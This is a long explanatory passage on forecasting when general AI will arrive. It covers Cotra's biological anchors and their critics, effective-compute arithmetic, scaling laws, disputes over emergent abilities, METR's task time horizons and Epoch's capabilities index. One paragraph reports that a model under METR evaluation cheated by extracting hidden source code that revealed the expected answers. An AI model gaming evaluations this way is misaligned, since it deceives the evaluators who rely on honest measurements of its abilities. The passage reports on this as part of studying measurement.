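In 2012, a neural network trained on two graphics cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the current AI boom. Its designers trained it by backpropagation, which traces the error in a network's output backwards to determine how to adjust each number inside the network. Bostrom had thought this method unpromising in 1998. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well, and that brains don't learn that way. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections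 between neurons that fire together.

This history gives some support to the view that computing power sets the pace, because backpropagation was decades old and became impressive once machines were fast enough. It also shows that a forecast can be almost perfect about the hardware and wrong about how people will use it. Computers passed Moravec's figure in 2005 and Bostrom's in 2018 without becoming generally intelligent, so raw speed on that scale isn't enough.

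### From running a brain to training one

Both estimates are for running a finished mind. Developers have to train a neural network first, which takes far more computing in total. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report of more than 200 pages that tried to estimate from biology how much computing this training would take. She asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later published a guide to the report.

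She first estimated how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so she weighted several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
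| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
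| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors have most of the weight. Cotra started with the brain's operations per second and, as Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, assumed that the artificial network would need to be about ten times as big. She used trends in existing networks to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs. Finally, she multiplied by the "effective horizon", which is roughly how long a system must work before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for a program that guesses the next word, but it might be months for one that plans a research project. Cotra considered the horizon her largest uncertainty. It is hard to estimate because a long task may be divisible into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write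 a good next sentence can write an essay without training on whole essays.

Karnofsky estimated that the harder kind of training would cost about a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time. So Cotra next estimated how fast it would become affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's annual output.

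She combined the anchors with these trends to get a probability for each year. The chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. She thought the early figures were probably too high, because training could run into obstacles other than cost, and the later ones too low, because researchers would have time to find methods that didn't depend on enlarging the networks of 2020. She did not model wars, regulation or voluntary pauses by laboratories.

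### One wrong number

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares Cotra's forecast with what happened over the next five years. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing. Her large mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Crox estimated 200%, or a tripling each year. Computing was growing 3.6-fold a year, so "effective compute", the product of the two, was growing about 10.7-fold. According to the post, Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth, and the slower rates she assumed for the years after 2025 come to about 2.5-fold.

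She warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of her error came from that adjustment and the rest from the study.

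Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, had meanwhile extended her model in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's version, the median became 2030. Correcting a couple of numbers had moved it by 13 years. The 2030 date is right only if the anchors are roughly right, which nobody has been able to check, although some present the result as a vindication of the method.

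In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She had decided that a model could be transformative if it automated most AI research, even if it couldn't yet do other sciences. A dollar had also bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost completely automated by the end of the year, according to a summary of her post on Planned Obsolescence. The following month, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

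### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

Yudkowsky (2021) had rejected the whole approach before any of these corrections. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that we can't infer much from the computing a brain does about the computing needed by a program nobody has written. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would expect general AI in the year when engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts. Evolution and engineers may use the same resource so differently that comparing the amounts is pointless.

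He also objected to the assumption that new algorithms reduce the computing power needed at a steady rate. If they halve the requirement every two or three years, a ten-year-old method should match a new one when given about 10 to 32 times the computing power. *Bio Anchors*, an archived review of the dispute, includes a related challenge to play professional-level Go using only the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Almost certainly nobody could do it, even with 32 times AlphaGo's computing power.

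Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many factors of ten and human research effort by only a few. He thought that most reasonable ways of dividing the credit for progress gave hardware the larger share. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms, so some of the progress credited to clever ideas is due to hardware.

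Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, added results from chess. His standard was the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. With modern algorithms, a competitor could have won using about 50 times less computing. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, the winner could have spent well over 1,000 times less on computing. By this measure, hardware matters far more than algorithms. But Christiano pointed out that algorithms matter more if the standard is a 2015 program, because the old algorithms improve so slowly with extra computing that they practically never reach that level.

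Mark Xu offered the best reconciliation in the thread. He suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra computing power helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. An old chatbot that matches keywords gains almost nothing from a supercomputer, while a large neural network gains a great deal. Overall progress can then be smooth even though no single method would have kept improving. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, asked why the trend should stay the same when a quite different algorithm takes over, and nobody gave her a very satisfying reason.

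Later evidence fits Xu's picture quite well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments and earlier studies explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing, so a developer with little computing power would hardly have noticed the largest algorithmic advance of the period.

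Yudkowsky was therefore right that an estimate based on the brain can't show how much computing general AI needs, but less right that a new paradigm would soon make such calculations useless. Astral Codex Ten finds no such shift up to early 2026, although it counts letting models compute for longer before they answer, from about 2024, as a smaller break in the trend. It also gives him credit for the simpler argument that even if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, the many people looking for something better would probably find it sooner.

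### What a factor of ten costs

Not knowing how much computing general AI requires matters less the faster effective compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A requirement ten times higher then delays arrival by 1 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(15), or about 0.85 years. If computing stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the delay is 1 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(3), or about 2.1 years.

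GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Growth of 10.7-fold a year brings the 2026 equivalent to about 1.5 × 10<sup>29</sup>, measured in operations with 2020 algorithms. This is already past Cotra's lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%.

| Anchor | Factor still missing in 2026 | Wait if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Wait if only algorithms improve, threefold a year |
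|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 700 | 2.4 years | 6 years |
| Medium horizon | 200,000 | 4.5 years | 11 years |
| Long horizon | 70 million | 6.7 years | 16 years |
| Evolution | 700 billion | 10 years | 25 years |

The first and last requirements differ by a factor of a billion, but if 15-fold growth continues, their dates are less than eight years apart, so the choice of anchor makes little difference to the forecast. If computing did not grow and algorithms improved at Cotra's original 30% a year, each factor of ten would take almost nine years, and the same billion-fold range would span most of a century.

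Estimates of efficiency gains vary even more than this. The factor of three comes from studies of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of prediction error. Late in 2025, Aaron Scher estimated that the computing needed to match an existing model might fall as much as 60-fold in a year. Combined with fivefold growth in computing a year, that rate would give a tenfold gain in under five months. But matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The higher figure is therefore much more useful for predicting how soon a rival could copy general AI than for predicting when someone will first build it.

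### How long the growth can last

The computing used in the largest training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for long, partly because it would become too expensive. If the price of computing falls by a quarter each year, as Cotra assumed, spending on the largest run has to rise almost fourfold a year. Starting from $1 billion, it would reach about $300 billion, or 1% of American annual output, in a little over four years. Developers can delay this by training for longer, but a run that lasts several years would finish with an out-of-date design.

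A calculation based on chips gives a similar answer. According to Epoch AI figures in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that computing power doubles annually. The 96 largest known AI data centres have the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the two biggest together have about 2.1 million. A run that filled one of those two sites would use about a fifteenth of the total. If that share doubled every year, the largest run would need the entire total after four years.

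AI companies can also grow by taking hardware that other buyers would have had, and this seems to be happening. Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 supercomputer ranking, the fewest ever, and ITPro attributes this to a shortage of memory and other components, which AI companies are buying up. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the combined speed of the 500 ranked machines rose just 4.4% in six months. Once AI companies have most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as factories increase production.

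LineShine uses 42 megawatts of electricity. A 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs would need 4,000 to 16,000 megawatts by 2030, as much as several large nuclear power stations produce. Developers can spread a run across several sites, but power plants and grid connections take years to build.

Text is also running short. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers can generate huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and computer programs, and they now train models on these too. Karnofsky had worried about a shortage of practice, which is harder to make up. To train a model by trial and error, developers have to give it a vast number of attempts at the task, and nobody knows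 how to arrange a million attempts at running a laboratory for a year. If general AI requires that kind of practice, buying more chips won't be enough.

None of these limits has a firm date, but several calculations point to around 2030. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise forecast that computing would start growing more slowly in about four years. If 15-fold growth lasted until 2030 and computing then stayed level, effective compute would reach nearly 10<sup>34</sup> operations, most of the way to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The long-horizon anchor would still be about 1,300 times higher. Closing that gap would take between six and seven years if efficiency tripled each year, but 27 years if it rose 30% a year. The slower rate is a real possibility, because the largest algorithmic gains may fade when computing power stops growing if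 they depend on that growth, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

On this view, the chance of general AI arriving in any one year should be unusually high while the boom lasts and lower afterwards. In Cotra's 2022 forecast, for example, the cumulative probability rises by nearly four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only one a year during the 2040s. The timing has since moved forward, but a forecaster still needs to estimate how much effective compute is enough. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, now estimates this from the length of the programming tasks that existing models can complete, rather than from the brain.

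## The view that measured performance shows the pace

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with the brain can measure AI systems directly. If scores on a good test have risen steadily for years, they can plot the scores against time and extend the line to the level that matters, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings. On this view, they don't need a theory of intelligence or a list of the discoveries still to come.

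### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well this method works for other technologies. They took the yearly cost of a product, such as a transistor or a kilogram of polystyrene, and converted it to a logarithm, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. They modelled that logarithm as a random walk with drift:

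y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + n<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n<sub>t</sub> is a random shock whose typical size is K. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. The cost falls about 10% in an average year but rises in roughly one year out of four.

Shocks in this model are permanent. After a bad year, the cost doesn't drop back to the old line but continues falling from its new, higher level. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest figure, apply the average yearly change, and expect errors to accumulate. With m past yearly changes to learn from and a forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error, in units of K<sup>2</sup>, is

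(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and no amount of past data reduces it. The term τ<sup>2</sup>/m comes from misjudging the drift, since even a small error in the yearly rate becomes large over twenty years. A longer record shrinks this term. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K from the same data, and it is close to 1 when the record is long. Taking the square root gives the typical error, in units of an ordinary yearly shock.

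| Years ahead | Typical error with a 5-year record | Typical error with a 30-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. They then repeatedly picked a past year and used only the previous six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once the model allowed for these runs, it matched the errors well. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic on average.

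This is good evidence that a crude extrapolation can come with realistic error bars. But Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 14% a year. A forecaster who had expected its cost to fall as that of transistors did would have been badly wrong. They also warn that costs are hard to compare when the product changes. Televisions change from decade to decade in a way that kilowatt-hours don't, and AI performance is much more like televisions.

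They also found that fast-improving technologies are more erratic, with K roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement plus a small constant. The error in a forecast date, measured in years, is the error in the logarithm divided by the drift. Fast progress therefore brings a milestone closer, but it doesn't make the number of years to a milestone at a given distance much easier to predict.

### Scaling laws

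The most regular trend in AI has size and data on the horizontal axis instead of time. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss measures how little probability it gave, on average, to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that loss. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted

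L = 1.69 + 406/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/D<sup>0.28</sup>

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The constant 1.69 is a floor, the part of human text that no model could predict. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

The paper's large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger, which takes about 100 times as much computing, lowers the loss to 1.81. This is equivalent to going from choosing blindly among 6.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.1.

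Developers can use such formulas to predict a model's loss before they train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. The formulas are less reliable for predicting where improvement ends. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla formula to data they had reconstructed from a published chart, and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original and refitted formulas give nearly the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97, but they put the remaining possible improvement at 0.25 and 0.16 respectively.

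A bigger problem for forecasting general AI is that a low loss is useful only for the abilities that come with it. Even if forecasters know that a model's loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.81, they can't tell from this whether the model will be able to prove theorems or run a business.

### Whether skills appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected skills that small models lacked and larger ones had, with little sign of improvement in between. One was two- and three-digit arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as the computing used to train them increased by several factors of ten, and then the 13-billion-parameter version did much better. If most skills appear this way, forecasters can't tell from flat scores that a jump is coming.

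In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps often come from how the tests are scored. For example, a test might give a point only if all ten parts of an answer are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a point is the accuracy on one part raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each part | Chance that all ten are right |
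|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task has many parts and is scored all-or-nothing, a model that improves from 50% to 80% on each part seems to have learned almost nothing, while one that improves from 80% to 99% seems to have made a leap. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden jumps mostly became gradual improvements.

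They were probably right about many of the examples, but this is of limited help to a forecaster. People who use a calculator or design a bridge need the whole answer to be right, so a score that gives partial credit doesn't measure what matters to them. Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models stayed at chance on certain tests until their loss fell below a particular value, even when the researchers used a smooth measure. To predict a jump from gradual improvement, a forecaster also needs earlier measurements of that improvement and must know how it translates into the score that matters.

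That translation is hard even for ordinary multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and other colleagues showed why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025). The probability that a model gives to the right answer rises fairly predictably with scale. But its score also depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong answers listed, which can rise or fall as the model grows.

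Other recent attempts have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the setup, such as the text used to measure the loss, could change the pattern completely. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple were more hopeful, finding that a simple formula predicted test accuracy well when they kept the ratio of data to model size fixed. Their models had up to 17 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that they could sometimes predict a jump in performance by giving small models extra training on the task, but only for models trained with up to four times as much computing. Computing has recently grown about fivefold a year, so this would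 give about ten months' notice.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) sensibly argues that extrapolation is often the best way to predict progress on tasks that AI systems can already do at a minimal level, but a poor way to predict when they will gain skills they don't have. He reproduces AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It leaves out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, because none of them had a trend worth extending. By 2025, these were the skills people talked about most.

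### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

A single test is also a poor basis for a long trend because models soon reach its maximum score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often happens to leading tests within two years. To avoid this limit, METR designed a scale based on the length of task that a model can complete, which can in principle be extended indefinitely.

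METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI model's time horizon. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful human attempts. Each AI model tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

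A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's original analysis gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

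The time people need for a task turned out to be a good guide to how hard it is for AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models at the time almost always completed tasks that take people under four minutes, and rarely completed those that take over four hours. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 3.6 hours.

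| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR's January table. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the calculation that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is only a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress.

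### From a doubling time to a date

The January table gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days for models released since 2024. Several other estimates are close to four months. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the horizon for 80% success. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg, with METR's fitted figures up to April 2026, gives 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

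These rates lead to different dates. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a one-month horizon therefore takes log<sub>2</sub>(13.9), or 3.8, doublings. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. The dates below are counted from February 2026, when Anthropic released that model.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon of one work-month | Horizon of one work-year |
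|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months (January 2027) | 22 months (late 2027) |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 15 months (May 2027) | 30 months (mid-2028) |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2 years (early 2028) | 4 years (early 2030) |

All of these dates are for 50% success. A user who needs a model to succeed 80% of the time has to wait longer. GPT-5's 80% horizon in the original analysis was about 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, requiring 80% success adds between seven and sixteen months to every date.

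Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, which is a reason to prefer the 196-day rate to the 89-day one. But that reasoning applies only if the underlying rate hasn't changed, and here it probably has. The 89-day figure rests on about two years of models and predates the March correction. Four months is a reasonable compromise, but not a reliable guide very far ahead. If the horizon behaves like Farmer and Lafond's faster technologies, then with seven years of data, a milestone that the trend puts two years away could easily come at any time between now and four years from now. For a milestone five years away, the typical error is about four years.

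ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human timings. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if only one or two people completed it. Allowing for this uncertainty, and for people who tried and failed, changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But this would shift the work-month date by only 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months. A bias that grew with task length would matter more, because it would change the slope of the trend. Such a bias could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

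A doubling may also mean different things at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of that period's progress was less impressive than it looked. The recent speed-up is harder to dismiss because horizons grew from one hour to about twelve in a single year, in a range where difficulty does rise.

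### When the tasks run out

The curve's crossing point can be estimated well only if the model fails on plenty of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. That range spans four doublings, slightly more than the increase from 12 hours to a work-month. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this task set.

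Cheating also makes measured performance harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes, failures or neither. The amount of cheating depends partly on the model and partly on how well the tests protect their answers.

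METR responded by building harder tests. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement, such as grading philosophical arguments, than on programming. Longer tests therefore solve only part of the problem. Programming tasks can be marked automatically at any length, but many other month-long tasks have no answer key, and paying several experts to spend a month on each one is expensive. Whether the horizons apply to everyday research is also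 disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks they greatly overstate what AI can do there.

### Combining many tests

Epoch AI avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining dozens of tests into its Capabilities Index. The method comes from school examinations, where different pupils sit different papers. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between them. If models that score 80% on one test usually score 30% on another, Epoch can estimate how much harder the second is, and can then place a new model on the scale even if it has taken only the second. As models approach full marks on older tests, the index relies on harder ones. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

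GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The pace increased around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and it has been fairly steady since. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version.

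The index therefore supports the time horizon's evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but the two measures aren't fully independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train a model by trial and error. A test of unusual machine-learning problems, which models took without outside tools, showed no such change, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The acceleration may well be real but not extend to most kinds of work.

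A newer finding suggests a second speed-up. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is compatible with Epoch's steady line, because METR's figure covers only Anthropic and includes models the company hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could look like steady progress with a single step up at Claude Mythos. A chart of public releases can therefore be months late in showing a change of pace.

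The evidence for this second speed-up is still thin. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports two of METR's cautions, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to the normal pace.

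### Finding general AI on the scale

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection to all these charts. Nobody can show that a point on a capability index always represents the same amount of ability, whereas a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer. Statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "progress has doubled" therefore partly describe the scale. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a good example of this problem.

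The objection is strong against claims about speed but weaker against forecasts of dates. Russell and Norvig could make a forecast from chess ratings as long as the trend stayed straight and they knew Kasparov's rating, even if rating points didn't all represent the same amount of skill. Trends in AI have been straight enough to be useful a year or two ahead, but there is no agreed score on Epoch's index, or agreed time horizon, that would count as general AI.

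An AI system may not have a single time horizon across all kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. At the rates above, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 21 months. If the slowest kind of work trails programming by a factor of a thousand and improves at the same rate, it will reach any given horizon two and a half to five and a half years later. If it improves more slowly, the gap will keep growing, and the programming trend will be of little use for predicting when a machine can do nearly everything.

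## The view that general AI is unlikely within a few decades

People who expect a long wait for general AI usually think that the skills machines lack are much harder to build than the ones they have. Some think general AI is impossible, others that current methods won't produce it, and others that it will take decades. These claims need different evidence, but people often treat them as one. An argument against current methods supports a long forecast only if finding better ones will be slow. In 1902, an engineer could reasonably have said that steam engines were too heavy to carry a person into the air, but the Wright brothers flew the next year with a petrol engine.

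### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most famous early case against AI in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that when people act intelligently, they are rarely following rules. An experienced driver who sees a ball roll out between two parked cars slows down at once, without searching through a list of facts about balls and children. Dreyfus called this "knowing how" and thought it made up most of human intelligence. AI researchers of his day were trying to write down "knowing that", the facts and rules a person can state. He thought they would never finish, because a stated fact makes sense only against a background that people get from having a body, needs and a culture.

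Dreyfus's report made fun of a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old. In 1967, a program called Mac Hack beat him, and he protested that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess. His broader doubts about AI held up well. Simon's early predictions failed, as Dreyfus had expected, and by the early 1990s many AI researchers accepted that hand-written rules couldn't capture everyday skill. In 2007, Dreyfus said he figured he had won.

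But Dreyfus's main objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because nobody writes down the rules they use. He and his brother Stuart saw this in 1988, although they suspected that a network would need something like a human body and human needs before it could generalise as people do. Dreyfus died in 2017, before language models acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text alone. His argument against hand-written rules was good, but it gave little indication of how long another method would take.

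Brooks (2017), a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, thinks that general AI is possible in principle but that humans may not be clever enough to build it. He expects it much later than most commentators do. By general AI he means an independent agent with an ongoing existence, like an animal. He wrote that researchers were stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense they had faced for at least fifty years. As evidence, he pointed out that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

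Brooks was right about the programs of 2017, but the comparison is now out of date. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that models can now complete software tasks that take a professional a full day, and that Anthropic credits its model Claude with writing 80% of the company's code. The size of the gap Brooks described did not indicate how quickly it would close.

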